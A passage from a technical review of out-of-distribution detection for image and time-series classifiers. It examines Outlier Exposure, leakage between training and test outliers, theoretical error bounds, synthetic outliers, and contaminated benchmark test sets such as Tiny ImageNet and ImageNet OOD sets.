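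They ran two kinds of test. In the usual OOD tests, the network learns all ten CIFAR-10 classes and must flag images from other datasets. In open-set tests, it learns only some classes and must flag images from others. For example, it might learn four CIFAR-10 classes and have to flag images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Test outliers | No auxiliary outliers | 300,000 random images | YFCC-15M |
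|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Textures | 91.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Scenes: Places365 | 91.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Scenes: LSUN, cropped | 96.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Scenes: LSUN, shrunk | 96.1 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| Scenes: iSUN, shrunk | 95.5 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Open-set: other CIFAR-10 classes | 92.5 | 96.3 | 90.4 |
| Open-set: ten CIFAR-100 classes | 95.6 | 99.3 | 93.5 |
| Open-set: 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 91.8 | 98.7 | 89.3 |
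| Open-set: other Tiny ImageNet classes | 81.3 | 80.2 | 81.4 |

On the six usual OOD tests, the random images raised average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6%, and YFCC-15M raised it to 97.6%, so about three quarters of the gain remained with a different collection. The results differed greatly between tests, however. YFCC-15M was the better auxiliary set for Places365 and textures, but detection of the shrunken scenes was slightly worse with it than with no auxiliary outliers.

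On the three open-set tests with CIFAR outliers, training on the random images raised average AUROC from 93.3% to 98.1%, while training on YFCC-15M lowered it to 91.0%. The random images did not help with the Tiny ImageNet classes, which come from a different collection.

If the random images come from Tiny Images, as their origin suggests, this pattern is what one would expect from a shared source. But the source could matter in two ways, which have different consequences for a deployed system.

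One possibility is leakage of content, where the random images show much the same things as the CIFAR test outliers. The network would then in effect have been trained on the test. A developer who doesn't know which outliers to expect could not reproduce this advantage.

The other possibility is that the random images help because they look like the in-distribution data. If the CIFAR-10 photographs come from one collection and the auxiliary outliers from Flickr, the network can satisfy the training objective by learning to tell the collections apart. That doesn't help it recognize CIFAR-100 images as outliers, because they look as though they come from the same collection as CIFAR-10. When the auxiliary outliers also come from that collection, the network has to learn to distinguish images by their content instead.

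Hendrycks and colleagues saw something similar with text. Detection improved significantly when they processed the auxiliary sentences to look more like the in-distribution text, and they suggest that the network otherwise learns to identify the outliers from easy cues. A developer can use this advantage legitimately, for example by collecting auxiliary outliers with the same camera the deployed system will use. The experiments by Wang and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, because that would require auxiliary images from Tiny Images that show nothing like the objects in the test.

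Swapping the auxiliary collection is still the most useful check available, and it takes little work compared with building a new benchmark. It should be routine for any method that trains on outliers.

### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues attribute most of Outlier Exposure's success on the standard benchmarks to overlap between auxiliary and test outliers. They measured this overlap using features, the lists of numbers a network computes from an image before classifying it. Two images can have similar features even if their pixels differ.

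For each test outlier, they searched the in-distribution and auxiliary images together for those with the most similar features. The nearest neighbours came from the auxiliary set on the small benchmarks, but not consistently on benchmarks with larger images.

They also calculated the distance between whole sets in two ways. The simpler measure finds each test outlier's K nearest auxiliary images and averages the distances to them:

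distance = (1 / K·n) Σ_i Σ_k d(z_i, z_k)

Here n is the number of test outliers, z_i is the feature vector of outlier i, and z_k is the feature vector of its k-th nearest auxiliary image, both scaled to length 1. The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of images within each set to the similarity of images across the two sets. It is close to zero when the two sets look like samples from the same distribution.

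By both measures, detection got worse as the distance between auxiliary and test outliers grew. This supports the view that training on auxiliary outliers helps most in detecting outliers that resemble them, but it is weaker evidence for leakage than it seems, because the neighbour search used networks already trained with Outlier Exposure. Such a network should treat auxiliary images and any outlier it detects similarly, so their features may be close because detection succeeded. Features from a network that never trained on outliers would give a fairer measure of how much the sets overlap.

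The correlation also doesn't show why the auxiliary outliers resemble the test outliers. Both sets may come from the same collection, or the developer may have made a good guess about the inputs the system would meet.

### Results at large scale

Wang and colleagues then tested Outlier Exposure on larger images, using either Places or YFCC-15M as the auxiliary set. Some of the test outliers were artificially corrupted images or artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. Others belonged to new classes, such as unfamiliar bird species for a network trained on birds, or unfamiliar models of car or aircraft.

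Both auxiliary sets made detection worse on average. Mean AUROC over ten tests was 82.7% with ordinary training, 79.1% with Places and 74.0% with YFCC-15M. (These means are calculated from the individual results because Wang and colleagues' printed average for new classes with YFCC-15M does not match its columns.) For the easier set of unfamiliar birds, AUROC fell from 88.3% to 79.2% with Places and 75.2% with YFCC-15M. AUROC improved only for new ImageNet classes with Places, from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier set and from 75.1% to 75.6% on the harder one.

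Image size alone doesn't explain the failure. Hendrycks and colleagues' Places365 classifier also used large photographs, and Outlier Exposure raised its average AUROC from 66.5% to 90.6%. But most of the test outliers were noise, textures, emojis or other things quite unlike the scenes in Places365. On scenes from new classes, Outlier Exposure didn't improve detection, much as with the bird classifier. Training on photographs of kitchens and beaches can teach a classifier that these are not birds, but it does little to help the classifier detect a species it has never seen.

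It is less clear why Outlier Exposure did worse than ordinary training, since irrelevant outliers could have had no effect. The extra objective may have damaged features the network needed to tell similar things apart, or the settings may have been poorly suited to these networks. Either way, developers cannot assume that adding auxiliary outliers is harmless.

Outlier Exposure does not always help, even on small images. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, Wang and colleagues found an average AUROC of 79.8% without it and 79.6% with it. AUROC rose by about nine points each on house numbers and textures, but fell by five to nine points on the cropped and shrunken scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a gain of 12.7 points on LSUN scenes for a CIFAR-100 classifier, though with a different network and score. The benefit evidently depends on more than the choice of in-distribution data.

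### Gains on outliers unlike the training outliers

Leakage cannot explain all the results in favour of Outlier Exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs from Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers, and its FPR95 on emojis and other icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The Places365 classifier had a much worse baseline. With ImageNet photographs as outliers, its FPR95 on the same kind of icons fell from 59.1% to less than 0.1%.

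The CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on Rademacher noise also fell, from 47.6% to 0.5%, although the auxiliary outliers were web pictures from Tiny Images. The classifier must have learned something more general than what those pictures look like.

Hendrycks and colleagues directly tested the effect of the auxiliary outliers' source on a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. Average AUROC was 90.1% with the books and 89.3% with Wikipedia. The test outliers included emails, restaurant reviews and image descriptions, so neither auxiliary source was an obvious match for them.

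Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, asked how many auxiliary outliers a detector needs in anomaly detection, where the in-distribution data has no class labels. In their main benchmark, one class, such as photographs of airplanes, counts as normal, and the detector has to flag images from all the other classes. They trained an ordinary binary classifier to separate the normal class from auxiliary outliers.

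With the full auxiliary set, this classifier had an average AUROC of 97.7% on a benchmark of 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat the earlier method. Such a small sample can't contain many examples of each of the 29 classes that the detector must flag, so memorization of the test classes probably doesn't explain this result.

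The auxiliary outliers were again ImageNet-22K without the 1,000 standard classes, so they shared a source with the test set. But the normal images also came from that source, as with CIFAR, so the classifier could not use the source's traits to separate them from outliers. The result is decent evidence that a network can learn a useful notion of "not an airplane" from a few hundred pictures of other things. It doesn't show that the same pictures would work for outliers from a different source.

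Liznerski and colleagues also trained detectors with a single auxiliary outlier. The best reached an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. For each normal class, they ran an evolutionary search for the image that gave the highest AUROC on the test set, which is the kind of selection that the previous section criticized. The 79.3% is therefore an upper limit, and a developer who picks one image without seeing the test outliers should expect less. When the researchers searched for the worst image instead, the binary classifier's AUROC fell to 26.3%, far below chance.

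The 79.3% came from a different type of detector, which learns to place normal images close to a fixed point in its feature space and outliers far from it. This detector did better than the binary classifier when outliers were few or uninformative. It learns something about what is normal from the in-distribution data alone, so a bad choice of outliers does less harm.

Adding more random photographs does little to help detect some kinds of outlier. Liznerski and colleagues tried ImageNet pictures as auxiliary outliers for a benchmark of factory defects, such as damaged screws, and found that the number of pictures made almost no difference. The two types of detector scored about 66% and 70%, compared with about 99% for a leading method designed for such defects. A picture of a cat differs from one of an intact screw in so many ways that a detector can tell them apart without learning anything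 about scratches.

### Taking auxiliary outliers from the complementary group

A benchmark can be designed so that training and test outliers don't share a source. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) does this for time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart recordings or hand movements. It uses 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR for series with one channel and UEA for series with several. Each dataset in turn serves as the in-distribution data, and the others in its archive supply outliers.

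They sort these outliers into two groups. Near-OOD datasets are of the same type as the in-distribution data, such as other heart recordings for a detector trained on heart recordings. Far-OOD datasets are of a different type, such as audio. A detector tested on near-OOD outliers may train only on far-OOD ones, and vice versa. This is stricter than OD-test, which requires only that training and test outliers come from different datasets.

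Lunardi and colleagues present the rule as a correction to Outlier Exposure, which they incorrectly describe as explicitly permitting some overlap between auxiliary and test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues require the two sets to be disjoint, and removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images for that reason. They require only that the sets share no examples, so both can come from the same source. The new rule is stricter because it requires the sets to contain different types of data.

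Under this rule, auxiliary outliers helped only a little. Lunardi and colleagues propose a detector that compares the features of a series with those of the in-distribution data, and they can add auxiliary outliers to its training. The table gives its FPR95, here the percentage of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution series.

| Archive and test outliers | Without auxiliary outliers | With auxiliary outliers from the other group |
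|---|---|---|
| UCR, near-OOD | 12.91 | 12.56 |
| UCR, far-OOD | 2.12 | 1.90 |
| UEA, near-OOD | 6.05 | 4.94 |
| UEA, far-OOD | 3.30 | 4.21 |

The far-OOD result on UEA got worse because FPR95 rose from 1.32% to 5.55% in a mixed group of less common data types. FPR95 fell slightly in each of the five largest far-OOD groups. The auxiliary set for far-OOD tests is also smaller and less varied, since few datasets share a type with the in-distribution data. When Lunardi and colleagues added a technique that mixes examples to create more varied outliers, far-OOD FPR95 on UEA fell to 3.03%, slightly lower than without auxiliary outliers.

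The original form of Outlier Exposure did much worse. On near-OOD outliers, FPR95 rose from 67.0% with an ordinary classifier to 72.6% with Outlier Exposure on UCR, and from 62.5% to 76.1% on UEA. But the top probability was already a very poor score for these series, with near-OOD AUROCs of about 55%, so the failure may be due more to that score than to training on outliers from a different group.

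The rule also doesn't check whether the test outliers are out-of-distribution. The UCR archive includes FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, two datasets of the same type with the same series length, number of classes and number of test series. They seem to differ mainly in how much training data they provide, as their names suggest. The protocol treats each as near-OOD for the other, so it would penalize a detector for correctly accepting familiar data.

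The gains here are small compared with the fall from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, but the data, detectors and starting error rates differ too much to attribute the difference to leakage. A direct estimate would require training the same detector twice, once with auxiliary outliers from the complementary group and once with a similar number from the test group, taken from datasets that are not in the test.

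## When outliers seen in training can stand in for unseen ones

Developers who train a detector on auxiliary outliers can measure its error on more outliers of the same kind. To expect a similar error on deployment outliers, they have to make assumptions about how those outliers relate to the auxiliary ones. Theoretical work states these assumptions explicitly, but developers cannot fully check any of them before deployment.

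### The total-variation bound

Let A be the distribution of auxiliary outliers and D the distribution of deployment outliers, with densities a(x) and d(x). Let ℓ(x) be the detector's loss on an outlier x, which lies between 0 and 1. At a fixed threshold, one can set ℓ(x) = 1 if the detector misses x and 0 if it flags x, so that the average loss is the miss rate. The two average losses differ by

E_D[ℓ] − E_A[ℓ] = ∫ ℓ(x) · (d(x) − a(x)) dx

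The right-hand side is largest if the loss is 1 wherever d(x) exceeds a(x) and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total-variation distance TV(A, D), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and D give to any one set of inputs. Therefore

E_D[ℓ] ≤ E_A[ℓ] + TV(A, D)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. Developers should estimate E_A[ℓ] on auxiliary outliers kept out of training, since the detector may have memorized those it trained on.

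In a hypothetical example, a detector misses 5% of outliers from the source it trained on and 40% of all others. If 80% of deployment outliers come from the known source, it misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% of them. If only 10% do, the same detector, with the same test score, misses 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%.

If outliers from the other sources never coincide with those from the known source, TV(A, D) equals the other sources' share in deployment. The bound is 5% + 20% = 25% in the first case and 5% + 90% = 95% in the second. It is this loose because it must hold even for a detector that misses every outlier from the other sources.

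Estimating TV(A, D) requires samples from D, which developers don't have before deployment. Even a few early samples could give only a lower bound on the distance, not an upper one. If a classifier can tell equal numbers of auxiliary and deployment outliers apart with 90% accuracy, the distance is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The distance may still be large when a classifier does no better than chance, because a better classifier might succeed.

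The distance between two image collections is probably often close to 1, since small differences in cameras or compression can reveal which collection an image came from. The bound then allows a miss rate of nearly 100%. But training on web photographs helped detectors flag emojis and noise, so a useful theory needs a less sensitive measure of distance.

### Training against the worst nearby distribution

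Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the Wasserstein distance W(A, D). This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the inputs in A to turn A into D. If a new camera changes every picture slightly, the total-variation distance can be 1 while the Wasserstein distance stays small. Leaving out the in-distribution loss and terms that shrink as the training sets grow, their bound is

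E_D[ℓ] ≤ E_A[ℓ] + L · W(A, D)

Here L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an input moves. If L is 0.2 per unit of distance and the outliers have to move by 0.5 units on average, the loss rises by at most 0.1. The bound requires a loss that changes gradually, so it covers the training loss of Outlier Exposure but not the miss rate, which jumps at the threshold. L can also be very large for deep networks, because tiny changes to the pixels can change their outputs a lot. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting an error rate.

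Their method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), trains the network on the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the auxiliary outliers. Searching through all such distributions is intractable, but a duality theorem reduces the problem to a search around each outlier. For each batch, DAL does the following:

1. It computes the network's features for the auxiliary outliers and adds a small random shift to each.
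2. It adjusts each shift over several steps to increase the outlier loss minus γ times the size of the shift.
3. It raises the penalty γ if the average shift is larger than ρ, and lowers it if the average shift is smaller.
4. It updates the network to be uncertain about the shifted outliers while still classifying in-distribution images correctly.

On the CIFAR benchmarks, DAL's average FPR95 was between 1.99 and 13.46 points lower than that of ordinary Outlier Exposure.

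If the deployment outliers lie within distance ρ of the training outliers, the worst-case loss that DAL minimizes is also an upper bound on the loss at deployment, apart from sampling error. If they lie further away, the closest distribution that DAL covers is still W(A, D) − ρ from them, and the guarantee weakens by L times that gap. With a distance of 3 and a ρ of 1, for example, the gap is 2 and the guarantee weakens by 2L.

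Developers cannot tell whether their ρ is large enough, because that depends on the unknown distance to the deployment outliers. They also can't choose a very large ρ, because the neighbourhood would eventually include the in-distribution images and the network would learn to be uncertain about inputs it should classify. This is a particular problem for near-OOD data, which may lie further from the auxiliary outliers than the in-distribution images do.

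### Covering more kinds of outlier

Developers can also collect more varied outliers and hope that few deployment outliers are entirely new. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, support this approach with a bound of their own. Its most important term, the distribution shift error, is

max over h in H_A of P(h(x) ≠ h*(x))

H_A is the set of detectors that do as well as possible on in-distribution data and auxiliary outliers, and h* is a detector that does as well as possible in deployment. The probability is over deployment inputs. The term covers the worst case, in which training produces the least suitable detector in H_A.

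Suppose the in-distribution data are photographs of trucks and the auxiliary outliers are house numbers. A detector that flags digits and a detector that flags anything without wheels both separate the two perfectly. Adding textures to the auxiliary outliers rules out the digit detector, which doesn't flag them. In general, adding new kinds of outlier can only remove detectors from H_A, so the worst detector left is no worse than the worst one before.

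This theorem is weaker than the word "provably" in the title suggests. It compares two upper bounds, and the actual error can rise even when its upper bound falls. It requires the more diverse set to contain everything in the original set, so it doesn't help a developer choose between 30 classes of animals and 50 classes of vehicles. Yao and colleagues also assume that a single detector can handle both the auxiliary outliers and all deployment outliers as well as possible, which is plausible only for a very flexible network.

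Their method, diverseMix, makes a fixed set of outliers more diverse by blending pairs of them:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

It adapts the blending to the outliers so that the results aren't mostly images the network already detects. Yao and colleagues assume that a blend of two classes belongs to neither if λ is not too close to 0 or 1. Under this assumption, a mixture of a cup and a skyscraper is a new kind of outlier.

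The theorem also holds only if the blends are out-of-distribution, which this assumption does not guarantee. If two groups of outliers lie on opposite sides of the in-distribution data, a blend of the two could fall within that data. This seems unlikely for photographs, where a blend looks like a double exposure. But few deployment outliers look like double exposures, so the blends may add less useful variety than the theory implies. DiverseMix nevertheless reduced FPR95 by 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100 compared with other advanced methods. These are relative reductions, so a 24.4% reduction would lower an FPR95 of 10% to about 7.6%.

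Hendrycks and colleagues tested diversity more directly by exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. Their tests include one outlier for every five in-distribution images, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%.

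| Auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5 |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5 |

The first and last rows come from the main experiment. They are only roughly comparable with the others, because that experiment's eight test sets included CIFAR-100, which isn't a fair test for a classifier trained on it.

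Going from 10 to 30 classes added 6.6 points, but going from 30 to 50 added only 0.2, and further classes barely helped. Adding classes normally adds images too, so these figures alone don't separate the effect of diversity from that of size. Two other results suggest that diversity matters more. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its auxiliary outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has plenty of images but only ten classes. Hendrycks and colleagues also lost almost no performance when they used only 50,000 images from Tiny Images.

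Thirty classes may not cover what a deployed system will meet, even though the results level off after that number. CIFAR-100 classes are all small photographs of things, collected in the same way, so the fiftieth class may add little to the first thirty. The higher figure for Tiny Images suggests that outliers of other kinds could still help. The average also hides differences between test sets, and the earlier results on new scenes and bird species show that even a huge and varied collection may not help with near-OOD data.

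Concentrating on difficult outliers can also weaken detection of other kinds. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest auxiliary outliers more weight in training, detection improved for the most difficult test outliers but became slightly worse for noise.

### Synthetic outliers

A developer who cannot collect varied outliers could try to make them. The simplest method is to add noise to in-distribution photographs, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier trained on such images quickly memorized the noise pattern and was no better at detecting new outliers.

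In the rerun of Lee and colleagues' method, images from a generative adversarial network (GAN) helped the CIFAR-10 classifier far less than real outliers did. The same was true for a CIFAR-100 classifier, whose average AUPR rose from 27.4% to 33.0% with generated images and to 44.7% after further training on real outliers.

*Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identifies one reason why generated outliers help less than hoped. The developer has only in-distribution images to train the generator on, and uses a selection rule to pick outputs that seem out-of-distribution. Some rules pick images from regions where in-distribution data is rare, and others pick images the generator produced early in its training. With both kinds of rule, some of the selected "outliers" still show in-distribution objects, such as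 horses for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the classifier learns to be uncertain about those objects. In the paper's experiments, FPR95 got worse as the share of such images increased.

Their remedy, Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning (ATOL), doesn't require the generated images to look realistic. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. ATOL picks two separate regions of these lists and treats images from one as a stand-in for in-distribution data and images from the other as outliers. It trains the generator so that lists far apart produce images far apart, which should keep the two groups from overlapping. The classifier learns to separate the groups while giving the stand-in images the same features as real in-distribution images. If both steps succeed, the generated outliers also have different features from real in-distribution images.

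ATOL lowered average FPR95 by 12.02 points on CIFAR-10, 18.32 on CIFAR-100 and 20.70 on ImageNet compared with an earlier generator-based method. But its guarantee covers only whether the generated outliers are really outliers, not whether they resemble the inputs a deployed system will receive.

Zheng and colleagues explicitly distinguish two ideas of "real" OOD data. The first is the particular distribution of outliers found in deployment, which training data should resemble as closely as possible. The second is everything outside the known classes, and the classifier should be shown as much of it as possible. They adopt the second because they have no real outliers to learn from. A customer who wants to know how many outliers the system will miss still needs the first, because a miss rate is an average over a particular distribution.

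### What can be learned without any outliers

Since auxiliary outliers may be poor stand-ins for unseen ones, a detector that needs none might be preferable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper on when such a detector is possible. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm, given only in-distribution data, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as the data grows. The algorithm must do so for every pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions that the developer considers possible.

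OOD detection is provably not learnable if every pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions is possible. The difficulty comes from inputs that both distributions produce. Suppose half of the in-distribution images and half of the outliers are blurred beyond recognition in the same way. A detector should accept blurred images if outliers are rare and flag them if outliers are common, but in-distribution data doesn't show how common outliers will be.

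Fang and colleagues prove that even without such overlap, learning is impossible for detectors with a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures a classifier's flexibility, and a finite value normally guarantees that the classifier can learn from enough data. But any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and outliers could lie in any of them. For detectors based on standard fully connected networks, learning is possible in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 32×32 colour images has more than 7,000 digits, so the exception has little practical use.

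The results are more favourable with only a finite number of in-distribution datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each dataset, a single detector is nearly optimal both for the in-distribution data and for every outlier distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that far-OOD images can satisfy such conditions, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

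Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this picture too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learning, where a single sample size is enough for every distribution, from non-uniform learning, where the number of samples needed may depend on the distribution. The table gives their results. A distribution's "region" is the set of inputs it covers.

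| Assumption about the data | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution data and outliers occupy separate regions | No | No |
| The regions are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has limited size |
| Separate regions, and one distribution has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has limited size |
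| Separate regions, and the in-distribution region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the in-distribution data has a density | Yes | No |

The first row strengthens the negative result and disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The second row leads to a simple detector, proposed by Garov and Chaudhuri, that accepts an input only if no pair of distributions consistent with the training data would make it an outlier. With a gap of τ, this means accepting inputs within τ of some training example and flagging the rest. This detector never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grows.

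However, the developer has to know τ and measure distance in a way that separates outliers from in-distribution data. Pixel distance is a poor choice, since two photographs of trucks can differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a truck and one of a pickup truck. Network features may be better, but they separate only what the network has learned to separate. A developer who relies on τ assumes that deployment outliers lie far from the in-distribution data, much as a developer who relies on ρ in DAL assumes that they lie close to the auxiliary outliers.

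### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument, introduced earlier with the cat-and-dog classifier, that a network learns only what separates its own classes. Some detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is of the label. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from another distribution. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as outliers. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

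Density models also need an assumption about what outliers look like. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and in-distribution data can only be used to estimate the denominator. Auxiliary outliers provide a guess at the numerator, so the detector's performance depends on how well they represent the outliers it will face in deployment.

A bad guess can even make detection worse. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and kept only the combinations of features that best separated in-distribution images from one set of outliers. This raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average. But with one of the networks, the combinations chosen to separate out photographs of new object classes made the detector worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. In the illustration with invented numbers,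 training would lower the 5% miss rate but raise the 40% one.

They also trained a classifier with two ordinary classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class for outliers, which contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The experiment used only two outlier classes, and the class-count experiment suggests that more would help. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that an extra class worked less well than training for uniform outputs. For both reasons, the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't give a good estimate of its size.

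Li and colleagues go too far in calling some of the errors irreducible. They estimate the best possible performance with a linear classifier trained on the features of both in-distribution images and outliers. By this measure, over 5% error remains on the photographs of new object classes, even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. A non-linear detector, or one using features from other layers, could in principle do better. Garov and Chaudhuri's results also show that a detector doesn't need to know p(x | OOD) if the gap between the distributions is large enough. Li and colleagues' criticism is strongest for near-OOD data, where developers have little reason to assume such a gap.

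Outlier Exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on shifted inputs that it should still classify. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Tiny ImageNet-style object photographs as auxiliary outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. However, accuracy on shifted versions of the ten known classes fell by more than 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy, but they measured it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A developer who trains on outliers should therefore test both detection and accuracy on shifted inputs, because a network that learns to be uncertain about everything unfamiliar may also become uncertain about known classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a truck in the snow.

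## Test sets whose "unseen" classes were trained on

The leaks described so far teach a detector to flag the test outliers. A test can also contain inputs labeled "OOD" that the model has learned to treat as in-distribution. A good detector accepts these inputs, and the test counts each acceptance as a mistake. Including them usually lowers the reported score, but it can raise the score of a detector that responds to a picture's source rather than its content.

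### CIFAR dogs and Tiny ImageNet dogs

Many papers test CIFAR-10 detectors on Tiny ImageNet, although both datasets contain cats and dogs. The standard test therefore requires a detector to accept a CIFAR-10 dog and flag a Tiny ImageNet dog. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) noted that Tiny ImageNet includes six breeds of dog and estimated that around 15% of its test images share a category with CIFAR-10.

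They first relabeled whole classes, such as Chihuahuas and Persian cats, as in-distribution. Then they searched the other classes for individual images that also show a known object. For CIFAR-10, they relabeled 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images (12%, somewhat below their own estimate), 1,305 of 36,500 Places365 images and only 2 of 10,000 LSUN images. For CIFAR-100, they relabeled about a quarter of the images in both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN.

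The table gives the results of three published CIFAR-10 detectors on Tiny ImageNet, in per cent. As in the ODIN results above, FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted.

| Detector | FPR95, original labels | FPR95, corrected labels | AUROC, original labels | AUROC, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Classifier Discrepancy, which trains on outliers | 0.01 | 68.6 | 99.9 | 88.9 |
| ODIN | 0.46 | 55.0 | 99.8 | 88.8 |
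| Energy score, computed from all the raw outputs | 1.56 | 50.6 | 99.5 | 90.4 |

The original labels made the three detectors look almost perfect, and correcting the labels reversed the detectors' ranking by FPR95. Suppose a detector recognizes only that a picture comes from Tiny ImageNet, perhaps from traces of the shrinking. With the original labels, it flags all 10,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers and has an FPR95 of 0%. With the corrected labels, there are 11,207 in-distribution images, and the detector must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. Even if it accepts all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it must also accept 647 of the 1,207 relabelled ones, or 54%. Since it can't tell a Tiny ImageNet dog from a Tiny ImageNet teapot, it also accepts 54% of the outliers, which makes its FPR95 54%.

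The FPR95 of ODIN and the energy score are close to this figure, which suggests that both detectors had mainly learned to recognize the collection. But the imagined detector would have an AUROC of about 95%, while the real ones fell to about 89% or 90%. The two tests therefore probably differed in more than their labels, for example in how the images were resized.

Known objects among the auxiliary outliers cause a different problem. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Outlier Exposure on Tiny ImageNet's training images, without removing the cats and dogs. Classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.9%, because the classifier learned to make less confident predictions for some of its own classes. They then grouped all training images by their features. If one known class made up more than 80% of a group, they gave that class's label to the group's unlabelled images. This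 raised accuracy only to 92.3%, but it lowered average FPR95 from 50.5% to 40.9%.

### Contaminated ImageNet test sets

The problem is worse for ImageNet-1K, because its thousand classes cover so much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, treated an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any of these classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each common test set by hand and left out unclear cases.

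| Test set for ImageNet-1K detectors | Images that show a known object (%) |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5 |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 53.4 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some of these images belong to a class that overlaps with a known one, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Comparing class lists would catch most of those. Others come from classes that seem unrelated to the known ones but happen to show a known object, and someone has to look at the images to find them. Photographs of table knives also show plates, and many pictures in the "striped" class of Textures show zebras.

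Contamination penalizes the detectors that recognize objects best. Suppose 60% of a test set's images show a known object. A strong detector accepts 95% of those images and 10% of the real outliers, so its measured FPR95 is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61%. A weaker detector overlooks many objects in the background, so it accepts only 50% of the images with known objects, but it also accepts 30% of the real outliers. Its measured FPR95 is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%, which makes it appear better although it misses three times as many real outliers.

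Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer, a network type that usually classifies better than older ones, recognized the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which the test counted as an error. An older ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and so rejected the image, which the test counted as a success.

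They also tested the top-probability baseline and the Mahalanobis distance before and after removing the contaminated images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, allowing for how much the features vary in each direction. On Species, cleaning lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the baseline and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it lowered FPR95 by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore reduced the Mahalanobis distance's measured advantage by about seven points on each set.

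### NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set for ImageNet-1K requires checking the images by hand. For their own set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), they looked at every candidate image alongside a classifier's five best guesses, to remind themselves of the thousand classes, and discarded any image they were unsure about. NINCO contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of which come from Species.

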